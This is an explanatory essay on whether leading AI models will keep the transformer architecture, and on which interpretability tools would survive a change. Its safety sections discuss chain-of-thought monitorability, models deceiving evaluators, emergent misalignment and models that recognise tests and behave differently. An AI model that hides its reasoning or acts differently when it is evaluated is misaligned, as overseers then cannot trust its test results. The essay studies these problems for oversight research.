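# Will leading AI models stop being transformers before transformative AI arrives?

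## The question, the transformer, and what would count as leaving it

A transformer is a neural network that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers process each word separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly every leading language model since 2018 has used it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), it still underlies nearly all frontier AI systems. A frontier model is one at or near the best general capability available at its date.

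Most methods for looking inside language models or steering them from the inside were also developed on transformers. These white-box tools work on a model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) or its gradients (how much its output would change if those numbers changed). If leading models switch to another architecture, some of these tools may need only retraining, while others may not work at all because the components they act on are gone.

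The question is whether leading AI models will stop being transformers before transformative AI arrives, meaning, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the answer depends on definitions. Developers have been modifying the transformer since 2017, and some recent models keep only a minority of the original attention layers. Such a model could count as a transformer with more efficient parts or as a sign that the transformer is already being replaced. Forecasts differ even when the questions are worded almost identically. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a betting question modelled on a wager between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, stood at 64% for the transformer, while Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98%.

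### One token's path through a transformer

To process the text "The capital of France is", the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the English–German model of 2017). The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, which held 512 numbers in the 2017 model. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model also adds information about each token's position.

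For the last token, "is", the model starts with the token's embedding, and each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every token has its own stream. What a layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 blocks, each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

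In an attention layer the model multiplies each token's stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query for "is" with the key of every token up to and including "is". A high product means a good match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for "is" is the average of all the values under those weights. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once:

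Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so keys with 64 entries would give scores of around 8 in size before the division. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that much larger scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small to learn much from.

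A layer runs several such calculations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers each. One head might give most of its weight to "France" and so copy information about the country into the stream at "is". A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token draws on text after it. This design is called full attention. The layer compares each token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

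The feed-forward layer comes next, and handles "is" without reference to any other token:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, this network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Many current models have a large set of such networks and route each token to a few of them, an arrangement called mixture-of-experts. It does not change the attention layers, and hardly anyone treats it as a departure from the transformer.

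After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by a final matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should now have a high probability. The software samples a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

That next run needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The mask keeps these from changing, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. In the 2017 model, each of the six layers would store a 512-number key and a 512-number value, for a total of 6,144 numbers per token. The cache grows with the text, and every new token has to be compared with everything in it. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) name the two inefficiencies that many proposed alternatives aim to remove as the growing cache and training compute that increases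 quadratically with the length of the text.

The same architecture explains why the written reasoning of language models matters so much for safety. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Within a single run, information only moves upwards through the layers. The cache does not change this, since its entries for layer 20 feed only layer 20 of later tokens. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. A long enough chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through text.

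Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, using opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer, and find that it has grown only slowly across open-weight models. Limited opaque serial depth guarantees only that some of the reasoning on a hard task appears in the text. The incriminating part could still happen inside the layers, and nothing in the architecture forces the text to mean what it appears to mean. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial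 reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability offers comparable insight.

### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By Karnofsky's short definition, AI is transformative if it sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. According to LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry, AGI refers to capabilities and transformative AI to effects on the world. A system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might fall well short of AGI and still speed up science enough to be transformative.

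In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition underestimate the change it describes, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

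*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes the definition as vague, because even given examples of the relevant advances, it is far from obvious what it would mean for them to bring about change on that scale. Karnofsky had anticipated some of this criticism and gave a second, more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of several ways. One is being able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Because this is a test of capability, the line between transformative AI and AGI is blurrier in practice than the slogan suggests.

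This creates two problems for a question about architecture. The deadline is fuzzy, and people may only agree that it has passed some years afterwards. The system that brings about the transition could also be a specialised scientific model with an architecture unlike that of the general assistants of its day. Forecasting the architecture of the first AGI is therefore a closely related question, but it could have a different answer.

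### Three tests for "transformer-like"

Under the narrow test, a model is a transformer if full attention does most of the mixing between tokens. This test stays closest to the 2017 design, and it is stricter than ordinary usage. Counted by layers, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B fails it, because only five of its 30 layers use full attention. In the other 25, each token attends only to a window of recent neighbours. This is a form of sparse attention, in which a layer compares each token with only a subset of the earlier ones. Sebastian Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* still describes the basic transformer block in this family as recognisable, and few people would call Gemma 4 anything other than a transformer.

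The broad test comes from the rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*. A model qualifies if any direct form of attention does most of its mixing between tokens. Linear attention counts, but the rules exclude recurrence, convolution and state-space layers, with Mamba, RWKV and S4 as examples. A hybrid qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, measured by parameter count in the relevant layers.

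The trouble is that the line between linear attention and recurrence is very thin. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived linear attention by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a product φ(q)ᵀφ(k), where φ transforms each query and each key separately. The query then factors out of the sum over earlier tokens, and what remains is a running total that the model can update one token at a time:

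Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ,  zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ),  outputᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀzᵢ

The table S and the vector z hold everything the layer keeps about the past, and they never grow. With 64-number keys and values, S and z together hold 4,160 numbers per head, which the KV cache of an ordinary head exceeds after about 32 tokens. But linear attention is a different function from softmax attention, since an exact match would need a φ with infinitely many dimensions. It is also a recurrent network, because it updates a fixed-size state at each step.

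Dao and Gu started from state-space models and closed most of the remaining gap with attention. A state-space layer updates its state by hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ. When Aₜ is a single number aₜ, they show that the layer can be written as (L ∘ QKᵀ)V, which is attention without the softmax, with its scores multiplied entry by entry by a table L of decay factors. If every aₜ is 1, the decay disappears and the layer is plain linear attention with no normaliser. They also prove that any attention of this kernel type with a fast recurrent form must be a state-space model. So some layers pass or fail the broad test depending on what they are called, even though the arithmetic is the same.

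The distance test judges how different a new architecture is from the transformer, without counting layers. The researcher Leo Gao wrote it for the Manifold question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*. A model that is still recognisable as a modified transformer counts as a transformer. The transformer has been replaced only if the new architecture is "at least as different from Transformers as Transformers are from RNNs" (recurrent neural networks).

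*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a traditional recurrent network has to work through a text one position at a time, even in training, because it computes each hidden state from the one before it. A transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel. Information can take up to n steps to cross a text of n tokens in a recurrent layer, but only one step in an attention layer. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer of width d takes n²·d operations and a recurrent layer n·d². At a width of 512, attention would therefore need about a tenth as many operations as recurrence on a 50-token sentence, but nearly 200 times as many on a text of 100,000 tokens.

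The step was smaller, though, when measured by how many parts changed. Translation systems already combined attention with recurrent networks, which use embeddings and an output softmax just as transformers do. The main change in the 2017 paper was removing the recurrence. The test is therefore unclear for a model that uses state-space layers instead of attention, and reasonable judges could disagree. Such a model brings recurrence back, which looks like an equal step in the opposite direction, but it trains in parallel and can keep the residual stream and the feed-forward layers.

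### The tests applied to an invented model

Suppose a model has 48 attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward layer. Twelve of the attention layers use full attention and the other 36 use linear attention. Real models like this exist, including the very large Kimi K3. The 48-layer model fails the narrow test because only a quarter of its mixing layers use full attention. It passes the broad test because linear attention also counts, so all 48 qualify. It should also pass the distance test, because anyone who knows the 2017 design would recognise it.

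If the 36 linear layers were replaced with Mamba-style state-space layers, the broad verdict would reverse. To make up half the total, the full-attention layers would each need more than three times the parameters of a state-space layer.

| Mixing layers in the invented model | Narrow test | Broad test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 full attention | transformer | transformer | transformer |
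| 12 full, 36 sliding-window | not | transformer | transformer |
| 12 full, 36 linear attention | not | transformer | transformer |
| 12 full, 36 state-space | not | not | probably transformer |
| 48 state-space | not | not | arguable |
| 48 full attention, whole stack run four times per token | transformer | transformer | probably transformer |

Even the narrow verdict depends on whether one counts layers or operations. According to Katharopoulos and colleagues, a full-attention head takes about N²·D operations for N tokens and a head width of D, and a linear head takes about N·D². With heads 128 wide, the twelve full layers do more of the mixing arithmetic than the other 36 once the text passes 384 tokens, so by operations the hybrid is a transformer on anything longer than a page. At 100,000 tokens, the full layers do over 99% of that arithmetic. The narrow test counts layers, which is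 cruder, because anyone can do it from a published configuration and the answer does not change with the length of the prompt.

The last row of the table is an example of recurrent depth, where a model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The model still counts as a transformer under all three tests because it still uses full attention for mixing. But its longest path without readable text is now 192 layers instead of 48, and the limit on that length keeps long reasoning in the chain of thought. A change can therefore matter a great deal for oversight even if the model remains a transformer by every definition here.

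Other standards can classify the same hybrid in opposite ways. Under the checklist in Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a transformer-like model must have self-attention, feed-forward layers and positional encoding but may also have recurrent layers, so the version with state-space layers would qualify. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts any significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a new architecture. It also counts diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once over several steps, even though they can use attention throughout.

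Judging whether a model is still a transformer requires knowing its architecture, which the developers of most closed models do not disclose. According to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information was the first to report publicly on recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has asked companies to publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge how much reasoning could happen out of sight. Forecasters have had to write rules that allow for missing information. The 2027 question stays open until someone provides information about the winning model's architecture. Under the Manifold rules for the first AGI, the developer's own description decides if public information does not settle the matter, so a model its developer markets as "post-transformer" would then count as one.

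## What white-box tools need from a model

A common argument for optimism about AI safety starts from the fact that developers can open a neural network and change anything inside it. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) introduced it as the "white box argument". Later that year, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded it in *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). Part of the argument depends on details that a new architecture could remove, though the rest would hold for almost any architecture.

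The argument starts from access. A network is a computer program, so its developers can read and overwrite every weight and activation at almost no cost, whereas electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. This access lets them train by gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation computes, for all the weights θ at once, how a small change would affect a loss L, which is any measure of error the developers choose. The software then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

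θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η sets the size of the step. The calculation covers everything in the network that affects the loss, so Belrose thinks it is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill its developers, the circuitry for the plot would not improve its performance, and training would tend to dismantle that circuitry and reuse the parts. Parents and teachers have only role models, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably pro-social. Belrose and Pope conclude that AI should be easier to align than people.

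### Objections and replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the first step. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (Soares, 2023), he agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having them and understanding how the network works, and thought interpretability research was too slow to close it. Pope replied that Soares had misread the claim, because "white box" was about optimisation, which works better with access to the weights even if the person running it has no idea how the network functions. Belrose had defended the label similarly, pointing out that running a gradient-based optimiser on a network takes essentially no resources.

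The claim still holds, but it is narrower than many readers thought. It doesn't help anyone check a finished model for hidden plans.

Soares also argued that researchers who came to understand a network well would probably notice inefficiencies in its architecture before they learned how to align it, and that developers would then switch to better architectures. If so, successful interpretability research could make its own tools out of date.

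The second step has a different weakness, because gradient descent pushes a network towards whatever the loss rewards. The researcher Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's essay, worried about the difference between what looks good to human evaluators and what they want. If evaluators systematically prefer answers that only look good, training will favour models that deceive them, and precise control over the weights does not prevent this. Pope's answer, from the exchange with Soares, is that human values are easy for a network to learn and use in its decisions, so a model should become aligned before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Marks thought that deception of evaluators might appear suddenly with scale, because training selects for it only once a model can do it well. If so, the good behaviour of weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones.

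Byrnes mainly objected that the conclusion holds only for AI trained much as language models were in 2023. Byrnes expects powerful AI to keep changing its own weights as it works, so every test result would be open to question as soon as the system learned something new. Byrnes therefore asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay in advance for the case where the most powerful AI turns out to be trained in a meaningfully different way. Belrose refused, replying that the argument covers any system that developers align by white-box optimisation, and that developers can include continued learning in their experiments.

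Kaj Sotala, another commenter, was more hopeful than Byrnes about interpretability. Sotala expected a fairly rigorous toolkit in less than a decade, provided developers didn't keep switching to architectures that work by entirely different mechanisms and make the earlier work irrelevant. Belrose and Sotala could both be right, since Belrose was discussing training a network and Sotala was discussing reading one.

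### Shaping needs gradients, reading needs structure

To shape a model by gradient descent, developers need its weights and a differentiable network, meaning roughly that small changes to the weights produce small, computable changes in the output. Developers already train state-space models, looped transformers and diffusion language models by gradient descent, so all three qualify.

Shaping also doesn't require much understanding. OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’* reports that they could bring such a model back to good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples of secure code. The fine-tuning would work the same way on a network with no attention layers.

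Sampling a token is not differentiable, so when developers train a model on long written reasoning, they usually estimate the gradient from the rewards of many sampled answers. This still adjusts weights throughout the network, but the signal is cruder because it reflects how well whole answers scored, not which step went wrong. A system that rewrote its own weights by some other rule after release would be a bigger problem. Byrnes suspects that a person can harbour a secret desire for years because the brain, similarly, edits desires mainly by a method much cruder than gradient descent.

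Interpretability asks more of the architecture, and how much more depends on the tool.

### Tools that need only a vector

Suppose a model reads the text "The capital of France is", and let h be the residual-stream vector at "is" after, say, layer 20. Several tools need only a vector like h, recorded at the same place in the model each time.

A linear probe is the simplest. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, for example true and false statements, record h for each one, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that

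p = σ(w·h + b)

predicts the label. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p works as a probability. If h has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 parameters and costs almost nothing to run. It works if the information lies roughly along one direction in h. A high score shows that the information is present there, but the model may not be using it.

A steering vector changes the activation instead of reading it. The usual recipe takes two sets of texts, A and B, that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude replies. The researchers subtract the average activations and add a multiple of the difference back in while the model runs:

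v = mean(h over A) − mean(h over B),  h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Adding the vector works only if later layers respond sensibly to it. The residual stream makes that more likely, because v is one more term in its running sum.

Sparse autoencoders are for cases where researchers do not know in advance what to look for. A single entry of h usually has no clear meaning, so the autoencoder rewrites h as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary of learned directions, called features:

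f = max(0, W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training makes ĥ close to h while penalising the total size of the entries in f, which leaves most of them at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic's introduction for general readers, calls the method dictionary learning and gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts a model might represent. The method assumes that the model stores concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time, and its formula does not refer to attention.

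A sparse autoencoder finds features, but a person or another model must then work out what each one means (AI Beat, 2026). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that uses ordinary text as the intermediate representation instead. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information.

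*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. But Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, stresses that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researchers decode. Dubach also worries that if developers reward models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models will learn to satisfy the reader and the audit will lose its value. The method again needs a vector from a fixed place in the model's architecture, plus enough computing power to train the two language models around it.

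### Tools that need particular parts

The logit lens depends on the residual stream being a running sum. It takes the vector h_ℓ from layer ℓ and applies the model's last step to it early, normalising it and multiplying it by the output matrix W_U:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

This makes sense because the final vector is h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, so the lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. A researcher might see "Paris" rise from a very low rank to first place over a few layers. The method needs the intermediate vectors to be in the same space as the output matrix's input. In some transformers, the early layers use that space differently and the lens gives nonsense, which researchers can partly correct by fitting a small transformation for each layer.

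Activation patching tests what causes an answer. The researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is". They then repeat the Italian run, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the French run. If D is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the effect of that activation is

(D_patched − D_Italy) / (D_France − D_Italy)

A value near 1 means this activation alone is enough to restore "Paris", and a value near 0 means it has no effect on its own. With 48 layers and five tokens, testing every stream vector takes 240 runs. Gradients can quickly approximate all 240 results at once.

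Patching works in some form on any network with matching activations in the two runs, but it suits transformers especially well. A transformer keeps what it computes at "France" in that token's own stream vectors and KV cache entries, so a researcher can replace it separately. A recurrent layer keeps all the earlier tokens in one shared memory. Researchers can still replace the whole memory, but this shows much less about where the answer came from.

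Transcoders need feed-forward layers. They resemble sparse autoencoders, but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input rather than to reconstruct the input. A good transcoder can therefore replace the layer with a sparse set of labelled features that compute approximately the same output.

Attribution graphs, which are built from transcoders, need the most from a model. Researchers replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features, run one prompt, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values on that prompt. The remaining connections between features are linear, so researchers can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another exactly, as a simple product. The result is a diagram in which, for example, features for "France" and "capital" both feed one that promotes "Paris". The diagram describes the replacement model, so researchers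 still have to check it by intervening on the original. It also doesn't explain why attention moved information from "France" to "is", because the method takes the attention weights as given.

Attention-head analysis fills some of that gap. For each head, researchers can print a table showing how much attention weight each token gives to every earlier one. Elhage and colleagues also showed how to study a head from its learned weights alone. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. A large attention weight does not prove that the head matters for the answer, so researchers usually combine this analysis with patching. Attention-head analysis is more closely tied to the transformer than any other tool here, since the table can't be produced without attention weights.

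### What laboratories used in 2026

A system card is the report on capabilities, tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards are the clearest account of how a leading laboratory uses white-box tools.

Early in the year, Anthropic tried natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Dubach reports that the same method found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

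In April, Anthropic gave white-box analysis its own section in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, explains that the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find which features had influenced a given behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Anthropic also used them to monitor training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes a pipeline that helped to decide which transcripts deserved a closer look. It sampled transcripts, picked out those where a worrying feature was in the top 1% of its range, grouped them, and filtered for concerning behaviour.

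By September the tools had a somewhat different role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the white-box analyses under "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to tests for deliberate underperformance, where they help show how far to trust the behavioural results. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk to "low", from the "very low" it had given for Mythos 5 in June (Anthropic, 2026). Its stated reason was a set of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change came from observed behaviour and not from anything found inside the model.

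The November card for Mythos 5.2 went further by quantifying evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the behavioural tests.

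OpenAI's use of white-box tools is less clear. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's description of using "probes" to identify refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities. These could be classifiers that read activations or ones that read only the output. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities. In its September revisions to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

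Some critics think these tools fall well short of what safety requires. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, as saying that nobody knows what Mythos wants inside. That seems an accurate description of the tools' limits. But they have become one of the few checks on whether a model's good behaviour in tests is genuine, and that check would be the main loss if a new architecture disabled them.

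### Refitting is already routine

Most of these tools do not carry over from one transformer to the next. Training starts from random weights and each network ends up with a different internal arrangement, so the direction that represents "deception" in one model has no particular meaning in another. Even further training of the same model can cause problems. OpenAI's researchers found that the persona features in their models could change drastically during fine-tuning, according to *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’*.

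Refitting a probe takes little compute and can reuse the same labelled texts. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more compute. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a single middle layer, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). If the stream were 4,096 numbers wide, the largest dictionary would have about 280 billion parameters, more than many complete language models.

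In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two small Gemma 2 models and some layers of a larger one. Google DeepMind reported that training the collection took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. A laboratory that wants to cover only one layer, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, can use much less compute.

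A laboratory that uses these tools seriously already refits them for each major model, so an architecture change that required only refitting would add little work.

### Three sizes of break

A new architecture disrupts a tool least when the tool *needs only retraining*. The thing the tool reads still exists, so researchers can run the old procedure on the new model. A probe on the residual stream needs only retraining whenever the new model has a residual stream, whatever kind of layer writes to it. Retraining mostly takes compute, and researchers can estimate how much in advance.

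A tool *must be re-derived* when the component it analyses is gone but another component does a similar job in a different form. For example, if linear attention replaces full attention, there is no longer a KV cache entry for "France" to patch. But the layer's memory is a sum with one term for each earlier token, so a researcher can work out the term for "France" and swap only that. Researchers have to do the mathematics and then test whether the new version of the tool is as informative as the old one, which may take weeks or years.

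In the worst case, a model lacks the structure that a tool analyzes. If a recurrent layer updates its memory by a complicated nonlinear rule, no table of weights between tokens reproduces what the layer does, so attention-head analysis can't be applied to it. Researchers would need a different tool for the same purpose, and there may not be one.

The size of the break depends on both the tool and the change, so a single new architecture can cause all three. The table applies the requirements above to one possible change, in which recurrent layers replace every attention layer while the residual stream and feed-forward layers stay. These are expectations based on how the tools work, though researchers have tested several of them on Mamba, looped models and diffusion language models.

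| Tool | What it needs from the model | Expected break |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a vector at a fixed place | retraining |
| Steering vector | a vector that later layers read | retraining |
| Sparse autoencoder | many vectors from one place | retraining |
| Natural language autoencoder | many vectors from one place | retraining |
| Transcoder | feed-forward layers | retraining |
| Logit lens | a running sum that feeds the output matrix | none, or retraining of the per-layer translation |
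| Activation patching | matching activations, ideally separate for each token | none for the residual stream; re-derived for the recurrent memory |
| Attribution graph | a running sum, transcoders and fixed attention weights | re-derived |
| Attention-head analysis | a table of weights between tokens | re-derived if the layer can be written as such a table; otherwise nothing left to act on |

A tool can run without errors and still mislead. The logit lens scores every word in the vocabulary whatever vector it receives, and a probe with enough parameters can fit labels that the model never uses. Researchers therefore need to intervene on what a tool found and check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted before they count the tool as working on a new architecture.

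## How transformers replaced recurrent networks, and what has changed since 2017

Neural language processing has switched its main architecture only once, from recurrent networks to transformers. The switch took a little over a year in research and three years in Google's translation service. Developers have since changed nearly every part of the transformer, but their measured gains in training efficiency are much smaller than the gain from the switch.

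### How an LSTM reads a text

The usual recurrent network before 2017 was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads "The capital of France is" one token at a time and carries two vectors forward, a memory c and an output h. At token t it computes

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ is the token's embedding, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate fₜ sets what fraction of each memory entry is kept. The input gate iₜ controls how much of the new content gₜ enters the memory, and the output gate oₜ controls how much of the memory passes into h. The network computes iₜ, gₜ and oₜ from xₜ and hₜ₋₁, as it does fₜ, using separate weights for each. After "France", the network might store the country in some entries of c and keep their forget gates near 1 until it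 reaches "is".

In a plain recurrent network, the training signal tends to shrink as it travels back through many steps, so the network hardly learns from distant words. The gates were a fix for this, since a forget gate near 1 lets the signal through almost unchanged.

They also make training slow. Every gate depends on hₜ₋₁, so an LSTM has to finish each token before it starts the next, while the chips it runs on are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once. Engineers can keep a chip busy by processing many texts side by side, but as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, fewer texts fit in memory when they are longer. Linear attention also updates its memory token by token, but its update is a plain sum, which a computer can split up and add in any order.

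### Attention came first, inside recurrent networks

Early neural translators used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single vector and another to write the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They kept one vector hⱼ for every source word and gave the writing network a fresh average of them for each output word i:

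contextᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ,  αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The score eᵢⱼ came from a small neural network that compared the decoder's previous state with hⱼ. Modern attention layers also compute a softmax-weighted average, but the vectors averaged here came from a recurrent network.

BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English–French score from 17.82 to 26.75. A model with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the 50-word model without attention. An older phrase-based system still led on the full test set with 33.30. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a recurrent translator with attention and 16 LSTM layers. In side-by-side human comparisons, it made 60%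 fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based production system.

These recurrent translators already had much of what white-box tools need, including a vector for each token at a fixed place and, in Google's system, residual connections between layers. Bahdanau and colleagues could also print a table of attention weights, which showed the model matching "zone" to "Area" in "European Economic Area" and skipping the two words before it. So interpretability researchers lost fairly little in the move to transformers. This is only weak evidence that they would lose little in the next switch, because laboratories now have far more tools that could stop working.

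### From paper to dominance

Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence in June 2017. Their results against the main rivals were:

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training operations (German) | Training operations (French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
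| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, the base transformer beat an ensemble of ConvS2S models with about 1/23 of the training compute. In translation into French, it lost to every rival in the paper's table, but the big transformer beat them all with about a sixth of the compute used by Google's LSTM system. The big model trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, so other groups could check the result without much hardware or time.

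Some of the improvement did not come from the architecture. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) gave an LSTM translator the training techniques that had arrived with the transformer, along with its layer normalisation and multiple attention heads. Two of the transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, were on the team. In their setup, the improved LSTM scored 41.00 on French against 40.73 for the big transformer, and 28.49 against 27.94 on German. This put a recurrent network with attention ahead again on the benchmark used in the transformer paper, ten months after that paper appeared.

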